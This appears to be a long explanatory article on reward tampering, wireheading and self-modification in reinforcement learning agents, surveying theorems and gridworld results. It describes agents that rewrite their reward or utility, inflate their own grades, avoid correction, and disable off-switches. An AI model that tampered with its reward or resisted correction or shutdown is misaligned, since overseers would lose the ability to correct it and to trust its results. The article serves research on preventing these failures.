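# Reward-maximising self-modification in reinforcement learning agents, and the proposal to use weight-norm penalties

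## What does it mean for an agent to change its own reward or weights?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system, the agent, acts in an environment while a program scores the results with a number, the reward. Developers use it to train game players, robots and language models. They usually want the agent to collect as much reward as possible, because they assume that an agent with a high reward has done its task well. This assumption can fail when the agent can change the system that produces the reward, or change itself.

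*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical, generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. The agent submits moves such as Knight F3 and receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. The designer expects the agent to look for good moves, but a bug lets it also enter commands, including one that sets its utility function (the rule by which it judges how well things are going) to "return 1". Once the agent has sent that command, it rates every position as perfect. It has no further reason to play well, and the only remaining threat is that somebody might change the rule back.

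The command leaves the reward unchanged. The chess program still scores moves exactly as before, but the agent no longer judges anything by those scores. Whether an agent would send such a command depends on how it evaluates its own future. Everitt and colleagues proved several theorems on this question.

### Training in a small world

The basic terms are easier to learn in a simpler setting. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a grid of squares that holds an agent, a diamond, a few rocks and a goal area. The state is the position of everything on the grid. An action is a step to a neighbouring square, and the agent pushes a rock or diamond by walking into it. The reward at each time step is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks there.

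What counts is the reward over a whole stretch of time. The discounted return adds up the rewards and gives later ones less weight:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. If an episode lasts five steps and the agent gets the diamond into the goal area at the third, the rewards are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and with γ = 0.9 the return is 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656, or about 2.2. A rock in place of the diamond would give −2.2. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers usually set γ to 1 for language models because they train on the whole answer rather than on each word fragment separately.

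The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and the weights are the adjustable numbers inside it. Imagine the smallest possible case, a policy with a single weight θ, which at one fork in the grid heads for the diamond with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and for a rock otherwise. At θ = 0 the chances are even. After an episode, a training algorithm of the "policy gradient" family changes the weight by this rule:

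θ ← θ + α · G · (slope of log π(a) with respect to θ)

Here π(a) is the probability the policy assigned to the action the agent took, and α is the learning rate, which sets the step size. If the agent went for the diamond, the slope is 0.5. With α = 0.2, the weight rises from 0 to 0.22, and the probability of choosing the diamond next time rises from 50% to about 55%. If the agent went for the rock, the slope is −0.5 and the return is −2.2, so the minus signs cancel and the weight rises by the same amount. Large networks have billions of weights, and the algorithm computes a separate adjustment for each.

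### Signal, function, loss and goal

People often use "the reward" to mean any of four different things. The reward signal is the number, such as the 1 that arrives at the third step. The reward function is the program that produces the number, here by counting diamonds and subtracting rocks. The training loss is the quantity the training algorithm lowers by changing the weights. The trained policy's own goal, if it has one, is the outcome its behaviour reliably steers towards.

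It is worth being precise about the loss, because a weight-norm penalty belongs there. The weight norm measures the overall size of the weights, usually as the square root of the sum of their squares. A training loss that penalises the squared norm looks like this for one action:

L = −G · log π(a) + λ‖θ‖²

The left-hand term falls when the policy makes high-return actions more probable. The right-hand term falls when the weights get smaller, and the coefficient λ sets how much that matters. With one diamond in the goal area, the reward is 1 whether λ is zero or a thousand. Raising λ changes what the training algorithm does to the weights, but the reward function does not depend on λ or on the size of the weights. A designer could also subtract a size penalty from the reward, and only then would an agent earn reward directly by having smaller weights.

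Published training methods often have this two-part form. For example, the loss in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) has one term that multiplies the reward by the log-probability of the model's output. A separate term, with its own coefficient λ, penalises drift from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. This penalty depends on the model's outputs, not the size of its weights, but like a weight-norm penalty, it shapes training without being part of the reward.

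The trained policy's goal is the hardest of the four to identify. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model acts through a batch of episodes, the reward function scores them afterwards, and the training algorithm then changes the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (Ringer, 2022) argues that, because the model never receives the score, training is more like breeding dogs that sit than like teaching a dog that sits because it likes biscuits. Selecting the dogs that sit eventually produces dogs that sit, even if none of them is ever given a biscuit.

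Selection of this kind can favour several goals at once. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still went right. Reaching the coin and going right had earned identical rewards throughout training, so selection by reward could not have favoured one goal over the other.

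Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, draws a stronger conclusion: trained agents will mostly come to pursue things that accompanied reward in training, such as putting away rubbish, rather than reward itself. The argument covers a particular class of algorithms, and Turner said at the time that it did not yet analyse language models that go through reinforcement learning after initial training on text. Those models are now the most important case, and the evidence about them is more worrying. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied successive versions of an OpenAI model from one reinforcement learning run. Later versions sided increasingly with whatever they believed their grader, the system that scores them, would reward. A trained policy may or may not pursue reward, so each one has to be tested.

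Some agents maximise reward by construction. Everitt and colleagues (2021) describe a planning agent that simulates the future under each available policy, adds up the rewards it predicts, and follows the policy with the highest total. Much of the theory of tampering is about agents like this, and its results apply to a trained network only to the extent that the network behaves like one.

### What an agent could alter

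Textbooks mostly set the problem aside by definition. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, place the computation of reward in the agent's environment, on the grounds that the agent cannot change it arbitrarily. This is a sensible modelling convention, but it guarantees nothing about a real machine. The reward program for a robot runs on some computer, and a capable enough robot might get to that computer. The same goes for the hardware and code that make up the robot. An agent might alter any of the following:

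- The reward function. In one version of the diamond grid, two floor tiles hold the values of a diamond and a rock, at first +1 and −1, and a tile's value changes sign when the agent stands on it. The best plan for collecting reward is to flip the rock tile and then push rocks and diamonds alike into the goal area. A diamond and a rock together now pay 2, where before they paid 0.
- The input to the reward function. A self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving. The reward program is intact and works correctly on a false position.
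- The feedback that trains the reward function. Some agents learn from people what to value. Another version of the grid contains a "fool" who will always answer that rocks and diamonds are both worth 1, whatever the user really prefers, and the agent can choose to go and ask the fool.
- Its own goal. This is the chess agent's command.
- Its own weights, or the code and hardware that run them. A humanoid robot plugs itself into a terminal and patches its own code. A Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer, which also changes how it will act from then on, though nobody would call that a plan.

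The grid and car examples come from Everitt and colleagues' 2021 paper, and the chess, robot and rover examples come from the 2016 paper. All are thought experiments or toy worlds that show what kinds of change are possible, but not how often real systems make them.

Changing the reward function is particularly easy to confuse with changing the agent's goal. The forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* distinguishes the two, since a trained policy may never have had the reward function as its goal. Suppose training has shaped a policy to gather diamonds, and it wanders onto the rock tile by accident. The reward function now rewards rocks, but the policy will go on gathering diamonds until further training on the new rewards changes its weights.

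A change to an agent's weights counts as self-modification only if the agent brings it about through its own actions. Everitt and colleagues (2016) explicitly exclude ordinary learning. An agent that follows a standard learning algorithm behaves differently as it gains experience, but they define a policy over the agent's whole history, so in their framework the agent follows one fixed policy throughout. In a typical training set-up, a separate program computes the loss and updates the network. The agent is not modifying itself if that program shrinks the weights because its operators have raised λ.

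### Tampering, gaming and wireheading

An agent can also collect undeserved reward without altering anything on the list. In 2017 Popov and colleagues trained a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, with a reward for the height of the red block's bottom face. As DeepMind (2020) recounts, the arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face more easily than stacking did. The reward function was unaltered and measured the height correctly, but its designers had rewarded height when they wanted stacking.

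This is reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a flaw in the reward function without changing it. In reward tampering, the agent gets reward by changing the process that produces it. A better measure of stacking would have fixed the robot arm's behaviour, but a better measure may not help against tampering, because an agent that can rewrite the reward function could rewrite the improved version too. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) separates the two on much the same grounds, although it classes tampering as a special case of "reward hacking", which also includes gaming.

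The distinction between tampering and gaming is less clear when an agent alters the input to its reward function. The car with the faulty GPS has changed the information that reaches its reward function, which is tampering, but one could equally say that the function was flawed because it relied too heavily on GPS. Everitt and colleagues (2021) accept both descriptions and treat input tampering as a kind of gaming.

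"Wireheading" is the older word, taken from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. Authors disagree about how much it covers. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) applies it to any corruption of an agent's internal structure that secures maximal reward without achieving the designer's goal, such as a cleaning agent finding the memory address that holds its reward and writing in the highest possible value. Everitt and colleagues' 2016 paper uses the word more narrowly, for an agent that subverts the evidence or reward from its environment, and states that this is not self-modification. By that definition the chess agent does not wirehead, since it changes its utility function and leaves the incoming reward untouched. It is simplest to treat "wireheading" as another name for reward tampering, and to keep "self-modification"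 for changes to the agent's own policy, weights or goal.

Researchers usually regard an agent's fixation on easy reward as a failure to prevent, but one proposal would use it as a safety measure. Developers would give the agent a harmless goal that it can unlock by passing a moderately difficult test. Once unlocked, the goal would earn the agent more reward than anything else it could do. The developers would then raise the weight-norm penalty in the training loss, expecting the agent to lose the ability to pursue anything else, in a kind of artificial opioid addiction.

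## When does maximising reward favour changing the reward itself?

An agent that maximises reward will tamper with its reward process whenever tampering yields more reward than doing the task. This claim hardly needs a proof, but the proofs are useful because they show how much one has to assume about the world and the agent. The answer often changes with these assumptions, which include whether the agent can always access the reward process and which goal it uses to judge a future in which its goal has changed.

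### The dominance argument

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* gives the simplest proof. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent can always take a tampering action, which produces an observed reward of 1 in any state of the world. Actions that work on the task produce an expected reward of at most r, which is below 1. The agent maximises observed reward, so the quality of its work matters only insofar as it affects that reward.

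An agent that tampers at every step collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ). No policy can do better, since 1 is the highest reward there is. Now suppose the agent does a single step of honest work and then behaves as well as it possibly can. It gets at most r now and at most γ/(1 − γ) later. Constant tampering beats this plan by at least

1/(1 − γ) − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r

The conclusion does not depend on the discount factor, so it holds for both patient and impatient agents. With γ = 0.9 and r = 0.6, constant tampering is worth 1/0.1 = 10, and constant honest work is worth at most 0.6/0.1 = 6. One honest step followed by tampering is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6, which is 0.4 less than constant tampering. An agent that cares only about its next reward compares 1 with 0.6 and also chooses to tamper.

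The discount factor drops out only because tampering takes no time and forfeits no reward. Suppose the agent must first spend n steps breaking into the reward program and earns nothing during them. At γ = 0.9, tampering is then worth 0.9ⁿ × 10. With four steps of preparation this is 6.56, still better than the 6 from honest work, but with five it is 5.90, and honest work is better. A more patient agent will accept a much longer break-in. At γ = 0.99, honest work is worth 60 and tampering is worth 0.99ⁿ × 100, so tampering is still better even after 50 steps of preparation.

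The advantage also disappears if the agent can earn the full reward without changing the reward function. Everitt and colleagues (2021) mention this exception for a reward function that already gives every state the maximum. An agent also cannot count on a reward of 1 forever if its operators would notice the tampering and switch it off. But some real set-ups come close to the assumptions. A language model whose own grades serve as its reward can give itself full marks at any time, and models trained this way inflated their grades.

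### When repeated tampering stops paying

The dominance argument holds only if tampering gives the maximum reward repeatedly. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) studied a reward for which this is impossible. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. It gets a reward for finishing, and it also has three artificial "needs", numbers that start at 0.5 and grow slowly. The sum of their squares, 0.75 at the start, is the agent's "drive". The agent gains reward when the drive falls and loses reward when it rises. Metoyer then gave the agent an extra action that sets all three needs to zero.

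Pressing the button at the start earns a reward of 0.75. Another press earns nothing until the needs grow again, and the agent loses as much reward from that growth as it gains from the next press. Over a whole episode, the rewards for relief add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so they cannot exceed 0.75 however often the agent presses. Discounting does not raise this limit. Finishing the task quickly adds nearly 1. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the grid and found that each had a route that finished the task and earned well over 0.75 in total. On the best routes that used the button, the agent pressed it once or twice. An optimal agent would therefore tamper a little and still finish the task.

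The trained agents did much worse. Only 2 of 80 training runs learned the task with the button, compared with 71 of the same 80 without it. In a second environment, adding the button reduced the number of successful runs from 20 of 20 to 0. The failing agents' choices stayed close to random, so they had not learned to press the button constantly. When Metoyer penalised each press by 0.1, every run in the key-and-door grid learned the task.

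So a theory of optimal agents can mislead us about trained ones. A trained agent may never find a tampering strategy that would be optimal, and it may fail at its task because of a tampering option that an optimal agent would hardly use. The remaining results in this section are mostly about optimal agents, and they describe what an agent has reason to do if it plans well enough to work it out.

### The delusion box

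The dominance argument also assumes that the agent knows tampering will work. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers an agent that is unsure. This agent is based on AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the highest expected value. Nobody could build such an agent, because it would need unlimited computation, but it is useful for showing what the goal itself favours when ability is not a limit.

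In their model, everything the agent observes first passes through a "delusion box". At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a short program for the box, which can rewrite the observation before the agent receives it. The box initially changes nothing. A reinforcement learning agent receives its reward as part of the observation, so it can program the box to replace the reward with 1 and leave the rest of the observation unchanged.

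Let P be the probability the agent gives to the box's existence, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it behaves honestly. Ring and Orseau set bounds on the value of each option, given here as average reward per step:

- Using the box is worth more than P × 1.
- Leaving it alone is worth less than P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1.

These bounds are deliberately lopsided. If there is no box, they credit an attempt to use it with nothing and honest behaviour with a perfect score. An agent that prefers the box even on these terms will certainly use it, and that happens when

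P > 1 − P(1 − r̄)

P(2 − r̄) > 1

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

The table gives this threshold for three levels of honest reward. The right-hand column shows a less lopsided comparison, in which honest work yields a reward of r̄ whether or not the box exists and a failed attempt still yields nothing, so the agent compares P with r̄ directly.

| Average honest reward | Ring and Orseau's threshold for P | Threshold if honest work pays the same without a box |
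|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.9 |

Ring and Orseau state only that the agent will use the box no later than their threshold, and it may well start earlier. In their model the agent programs the box and acts in the world in the same step, so a failed attempt need not reduce its reward. If it doesn't, any probability of success above zero is enough. If failure does reduce reward, an agent that already receives more reward needs stronger evidence before it tampers. This gives some protection, but it weakens as the agent learns, and Ring and Orseau assume an agent that has explored enough to become as confident as it needs to be.

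Removing the reward signal does not by itself solve the problem. Ring and Orseau also examined an agent that aims for observations showing it has reached a goal, and another that aims to predict its observations correctly. Both use the box, the first to fake evidence of success and the second to make its observations monotonous, even though doing so blinds them to the world. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself. In a further version, where the environment can also rewrite the agent's code, the reward maximiser behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

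### Which goal judges the future?

The delusion box changes what the agent receives. The chess agent's command to "return 1" changes how the agent judges what it receives, and here the answer depends on a detail of the agent's design. Everitt and colleagues (2016) let each action include a choice of the utility function the agent will have at the next step. Write uₜ for the utility function at step t, and hₜ for everything that has happened up to the end of that step. A hedonistic agent maximises the expected value of

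uₜ₊₁(hₜ) + γuₜ₊₂(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ₊₃(hₜ₊₂) + …

and a realistic agent maximises the expected value of

uₜ(hₜ) + γuₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + …

These two lines differ only in the subscripts on u. The hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment, whereas the realistic agent scores every moment with the one it has now. The realistic agent also correctly predicts that its future self will act on whatever goal it has by then.

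Suppose the chess agent expects an average reward of 0.6 per step if it keeps playing well, and that γ is again 0.9. Playing on is then worth 6 to either agent. If the agent sends the command, it will stop trying to win, and its average reward from the chess program might fall to 0.1. The hedonistic agent uses its future ratings, which will all be 1, so it values the command at 10 and sends it. The realistic agent uses its present utility function, which still counts chess rewards, so it values the command at 1.

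Theorem 14 in the paper generalises the hedonistic half of this example. No utility can exceed 1, so no plan can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and a plan that switches at once to a utility function that always returns 1 reaches that limit. The proof assumes that utilities are bounded and that the agent can adopt the constant function at any time, but it assumes nothing about the task. A hedonistic agent can therefore never do better than to rewrite its goal, though it would be indifferent between the two if it could do its original task perfectly.

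Theorem 16 states that whatever policy a realistic agent has given itself by some later step, its actions are as good, by the original utility function, as those the original policy would choose. For the proof, suppose that at some step the agent is about to adopt a policy that would choose a bad action after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so the bad action lowers the expected value of adopting the policy. Keeping the original policy would have been worth more, which contradicts the assumption that the agent chooses optimally. A realistic agent may therefore rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but only in ways that do no harm by its original utility function.

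This theorem asks for a good deal more than Theorem 14 does:

- The agent starts out with a policy that is exactly optimal.
- It knows which of its actions change it, and how.
- Neither its utility function nor its beliefs about what it will observe depend on the modifications themselves. The world responds to what the agent does, and never directly to the contents of its code.

The guarantee also covers only situations that the agent actually reaches. A modified policy could behave terribly in circumstances that its own choices rule out. (A further theorem in the paper covers ignorant agents, which overlook the effects of self-modification and so have no reason either to seek it or to avoid it.)

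*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) gives an everyday version of the realistic agent's reasoning. Hibbard does not become a methamphetamine addict because he foresees that addiction would make him stop valuing his health and the people close to him, and he values them now. The prediction that he would be content as an addict does not count in favour of becoming one.

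### Small errors in optimisation

Real agents are never exactly optimal, and it would be natural to hope that an almost optimal agent makes almost harmless modifications. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, proved that this can fail badly. They considered an agent whose plan, judged from the start, is within some small amount ε of the best possible value. After t steps of possible self-modification, the value it stands to lose from then on can be as large as

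min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

Because of discounting, an agent with a small planning error can accept a modification that will ruin it much later. Viewed from the first step, a loss at step t counts for only γᵗ⁻¹ as much. If ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the maximum possible return is 10, and the bound on the agent's loss grows from 0.1 at the first step to about 1 by step 23 and the full 10 by step 45.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent would do this badly. They also found that an agent that optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world or the wrong discount factor does lose value, but its losses do not grow over time through self-modification. This is because it never makes a change that it judges to be bad, and its judgement is nearly right. For trained neural networks, which are far from perfect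 optimisers, Theorem 16 is better read as describing an incentive than as a guarantee.

### Keeping the goal and faking the evidence

Theorem 16 has a more basic limit, which Everitt and colleagues (2016) point out in a footnote. It shows that the agent will not change its utility function, but not that the agent will leave its observations alone. In the chess example, the original utility function equals the reward received. A realistic chess agent keeps that utility function, and can then pursue it by altering the chess program so that every move gives a reward of 1. This plan rates very highly under the agent's current utility function, and the dominance argument applies to it in full.

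Maximising reward favours changing the reward when the agent's goal refers to the evidence it receives rather than to the state of the world. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) compares an agent that maximises expected reward with one that maximises a utility function of the actual state, such as the position on the chessboard. Rigging the sensor raises the reward without changing the position, so only the first agent gains from it. Everitt and Hutter liken this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person the most pleasant delusions possible while making them useless to the real world, and which only the reward maximiser would enter.

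A utility function is hard to write down for a goal like making people happy, so Everitt and Hutter have the agent use rewards as evidence about an unknown utility function. This alone does not help. They prove that such an agent assigns every action the same value as an ordinary reward maximiser does, because a faked reward also makes the most convenient utility function look like the true one.

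Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to allow the agent only those actions after which two predictions of its reward agree. One prediction comes from the agent's model of the world, which includes its own sensors, and the other from its beliefs about what the referee values. The two agree when nothing has been tampered with. If the agent rigs its sensor to read 1, only the model of the world predicts a reward of 1 with near certainty. Everitt and Hutter prove that under this rule the agent's choices depend on the expected state of the world, and that it gains nothing by faking evidence. The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. How to give an agent suitably matched beliefs remains an open question.

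An agent that aims to maximise true reward can still fail if it cannot tell real rewards from false ones. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), imagine a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. They gave an idealised agent the aim of maximising true reward and let it treat the readings only as evidence. Even with a limit on how many states could give false readings, they constructed cases in which this agent did almost as badly as possible in the long run. The robot learns about the shower only by standing in it, and nothing there contradicts the reading. An agent does better when it can learn a state's value from another source, such as careful human evaluation or watching an expert.

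### Judging by the current reward function

In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the agent can alter the reward function directly. In this version, Everitt and colleagues (2021) start with an incorrect reward function. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the function gives +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. If the agent crosses the tile where a user stands, the user corrects both values. As before, the agent can also reverse either value by stepping on the tile that holds it.

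An ordinary reward maximiser adds up the rewards it will actually receive, each computed by whatever reward function is in force at the time. Consider a game with one rock and one diamond:

- If the agent leaves the reward function alone, it can bring in the rock and earn 1 per step.
- If it lets the user correct the function, it can bring in the diamond and earn 1 per step.
- If it makes both values positive, it can bring in both and earn 2 per step.

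The third plan yields the highest return. If γ = 0.9 and the game never ends, the agent will accept a delay of up to six steps to carry it out, since 2 × 0.9⁶ is about 1.06 and 2 × 0.9⁷ is about 0.96.

The agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the grid at step t and Θₜ stands for the reward values at that step. This repeats the hedonistic agent's mistake, with reward functions in place of utility functions. As before, the remedy is to score every future state with the current values, so an agent planning at step k should maximise the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ). Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation and trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a "Gödel machine", an agent able to rewrite all of its own code. A rock and a diamond in the goal area now count as 1 − 1 = 0 in the agent's plans, whatever values the tiles specify later, so the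 agent gains nothing by making both values positive.

At each step, the agent uses the values in force at that step, so if its values change, it may undo its earlier work. For example, it might spend ten steps pushing rocks into the goal area and the next ten clearing them out to make room for diamonds. A designer can choose whether the agent takes this possibility into account when it plans.

The aware version foresees that a corrected future self would bring in diamonds. The current reward function values each diamond at −1, so the agent walks round the user, stays off the value tiles and gathers rocks. It protects the reward function from everyone, including the people who want to fix it, but does not tamper with it to raise its own score. This usefully protects against accidents if the designers got the reward function right, but here they got it wrong, so the agent resists correction.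 Everitt and colleagues (2016) describe related problems for realistic agents. Such an agent, if its utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people want, has reason to turn itself into one that no longer learns. It may also stop exploring, since exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

The unaware version plans as though it will always act on the current values, so it sees no advantage in avoiding the user or stepping on the value tiles. In the example, it crosses the user's tile, receives the correction and gathers diamonds as the designers intended. But this result comes from the agent's indifference to changes in the values. If the shortest path to a rock crossed a value tile, the agent would take that path and reverse the value. It also has no motive to keep the user able to correct it, and would follow the most efficient plan even if that plan cut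 the user off from the reward function.

Everitt and colleagues (2021) tentatively suggest, based on earlier analyses, that Q-learning may be naturally unaware, and that some variants of SARSA, a close relative, may be naturally aware. Q-learning updates its estimates as if it will take the best available action next, whatever it really does. SARSA updates on the action it really takes next.

Both versions also depend on the reward function being private. If other people or machines can read it, an agent may have reason to change it, for instance to convince them that it is willing to cooperate. Neither version stops an agent from feeding its current reward function false inputs, such as a picture of a diamond. Everitt and colleagues suggest calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that has taped a picture over its camera presumably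 still believes that the goal area is empty, so it gains nothing. This requires somebody to interpret those beliefs correctly, which may be hard in a neural network.

### Agents that accept correction

It would be better to have an agent that expects and welcomes correction. An agent that learns its reward function from people still has an incentive to tamper, although it seems to fit this description. If its actions affect what people tell it, it can steer their feedback towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy, just as the agent in the grid can ask the fool.

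Everitt and colleagues describe two ways round this. In direct learning, the agent treats feedback as evidence about a fixed reward function, the one the designers intended. It cannot change that function, so it seeks only better information from the feedback. In the grid, it goes straight to the user. Whether this works depends on the designers' assumptions about how feedback relates to what people want, which the agent cannot check because it never observes the intended reward. If those assumptions treat the fool as no less reliable than the expert, the agent may ask both and average their answers. Seeking information can also be unwelcome in itself, and Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

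In the other method, the agent optimises the reward function that people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. The agent's real actions cannot affect that hypothetical feedback. However, the agent may ignore a real correction that people would not have made in the hypothetical case, and the calculation can require a great deal of computing power.

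A more recent proposal changes the goal itself. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a way to convert any "basic" goal, meaning one that places no intrinsic value on being kept, into a corrigible goal, meaning one whose agent accepts updates. It also proves that, under a condition on how the world responds, an agent with the new goal can otherwise act just as it would have with the old one. In the grid, an agent that optimised the new goal exactly could gather rocks as efficiently as before and would have no reason to walk round the user.

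## Why would an agent alter or damage its own weights?

An agent that tampers with its reward function gets more reward, but it is less clear what an agent would gain by changing its own weights, and sometimes it gains nothing. An agent can alter itself by accident, because it does not foresee an action's effect on itself, or deliberately, because the change serves its goal. It can also change through training, when its actions supply the data from which a learning algorithm computes new weights. These routes call for different precautions. For example, better foresight prevents accidents but also helps an agent find changes that serve its goal.

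### By accident

The ignorant agent described by Everitt and colleagues (2016) may change its own policy for the worse by accident. At each step, an agent in their framework chooses both an action and the policy it will follow from the next step on. An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function, but it predicts its own behaviour as if it will keep following its current policy, even if it has just chosen a different one.

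By Theorem 15, an ignorant agent assigns exactly the same value to two plans that differ only in the policy they install after the next action. A newly installed policy could affect a plan's value only through the utility function, the agent's beliefs about what it will observe, or its prediction of its own later actions. The theorem assumes that utility and beliefs do not depend on modifications, and an ignorant agent by definition leaves modifications out of its predictions.

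For the chess agent described earlier, for example, playing on was worth 6, and sending the command "return 1" would reduce the total reward it actually received to 1. If sending the command doesn't use up a move, the three kinds of agent value the options as follows. The right-hand column gives the main risk that Everitt and colleagues associate with each kind of agent.

| Agent | Playing on | Sending the command | Main risk |
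|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Comes to care only about survival |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Resists modification |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Damages itself |

An agent that is ignorant of self-modification does not aim to harm itself, but it can do so for any small advantage. If the shortest route for a Mars rover runs over a rock that will wreck its computer, an ignorant rover takes that route to save a minute. Everitt and colleagues note that agents are typically ignorant if their designers assumed that actions can never affect the agent itself, which is the usual textbook assumption. An agent with an accurate model of self-modification could still harm itself if the formula it uses to choose actions leaves self-modification out.

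### Whisky and gold

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) tests trained agents on a problem of this kind. The agent walks across a small grid to a gold coin, which is worth 50 points and ends the episode. Each step costs 1 point, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The grid also holds a flask of whisky worth 5 points. Drinking it raises the agent's exploration rate, the share of moves it makes at random, from 0.2 to 0.9. The agent can observe whether it has drunk, but the random moves make it take much longer to reach the gold, so it would do better to walk round the flask.

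The drink changes how often the agent carries out the move it prefers, and therefore the policy it actually follows, but does not alter the agent's weights.

Leike and colleagues trained two versions of Rainbow, a learning algorithm that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each possible move. They trained each version for a million steps in 20 runs and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Rainbow DQN, which uses Q-learning, drank the whisky, but Rainbow Sarsa learned to avoid it. Q-learning calculates its estimates as if the agent will make the best available move next, while Sarsa uses the move the agent actually makes. Only Sarsa's estimates therefore account for the agent's random moves, which is why researchers call Sarsa "on-policy" and Q-learning "off-policy".

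Suppose the agent stands just before the flask. Walking through the flask to the gold takes 6 steps, and walking round it takes 8. A drunk agent needs 40 steps on average. These distances are invented, and the sums leave out discounting and the sober agent's occasional random moves. Both learners value going round at 50 − 8 = 42. Q-learning values the drink at 5 + 50 − 6 = 49, because its estimate is based on the agent walking straight to the gold afterwards. Sarsa's estimate is based on the moves the agent actually makes when drunk, so it values the drink at 5 + 50 − 40 = 15.

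The result depended on switching off one of Rainbow's standard features. Rainbow normally adds up the rewards from several real steps before using its estimate of the value of the best next move. Leike and colleagues turned this off because, with three-step sums, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. The three real steps after a drink include many random moves, which lower the estimated value of drinking.

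Leike and colleagues attributed the difference between their agents to off-policy and on-policy learning. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that this distinction does not fully explain it, because two on-policy versions of Sarsa can behave differently when something interferes with the agent's moves. "Virtual" Sarsa updates on a move drawn from the agent's own policy, while "empirical" Sarsa updates on the move that really happened. In a smaller version of the grid, where drunken moves tended to lead away from the gold, virtual Sarsa and Q-learning drank. Empirical Sarsa abstained, as did an evolutionary method that judges whole policies by their total reward.

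It therefore matters whether the learner takes account of the moves it actually makes. Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, given enough experience of every move in every position, learn the policy that would be best if nothing interfered with their moves. They behave much like agents that don't know about the interference, even after plenty of experience of it.

Correcting this can lead an agent to resist being switched off. Langlois and Everitt also used a grid in which a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables its off switch. The algorithms that avoided the whisky disabled the switch, and those that drank left it alone. An agent that takes interference into account avoids it whether it comes from whisky or from a supervisor. A designer can get the right behaviour in both grids by treating the two cases differently. In the whisky grid, the learner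 can record the move it intended after drinking, rather than the random move that followed. Q-learning then treats the staggering as part of how the environment responds, and learns to avoid the flask.

These are early results from toy worlds, and they leave out the serious problem of permanent damage. The agent starts every episode sober, so a Sarsa learner can get drunk many times before it learns to abstain, but a rover that destroys its computer has no further episodes to learn from.

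### By choice

An agent that foresees the effects of changing its weights may do so deliberately. A hedonistic agent would give itself a goal that is always satisfied, as Theorem 14 shows. A perfectly optimising realistic agent accepts only changes that do no harm as judged by its current goal, so its obvious reason to edit its weights is to get better at achieving that goal.

An agent can still damage itself if its optimisation is slightly imperfect, as Tětek and colleagues showed. In an example adapted from theirs, a modification will make the agent fail permanently after an observation that has a 1% probability. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 per step, failing from the next step on reduces the discounted return by 9, so the expected loss is only 0.09. An agent whose choices can fall short of the best available by 0.1 might therefore accept the modification. Telling the agent that it makes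 such errors would not necessarily help, because its reasoning about them is subject to the same errors.

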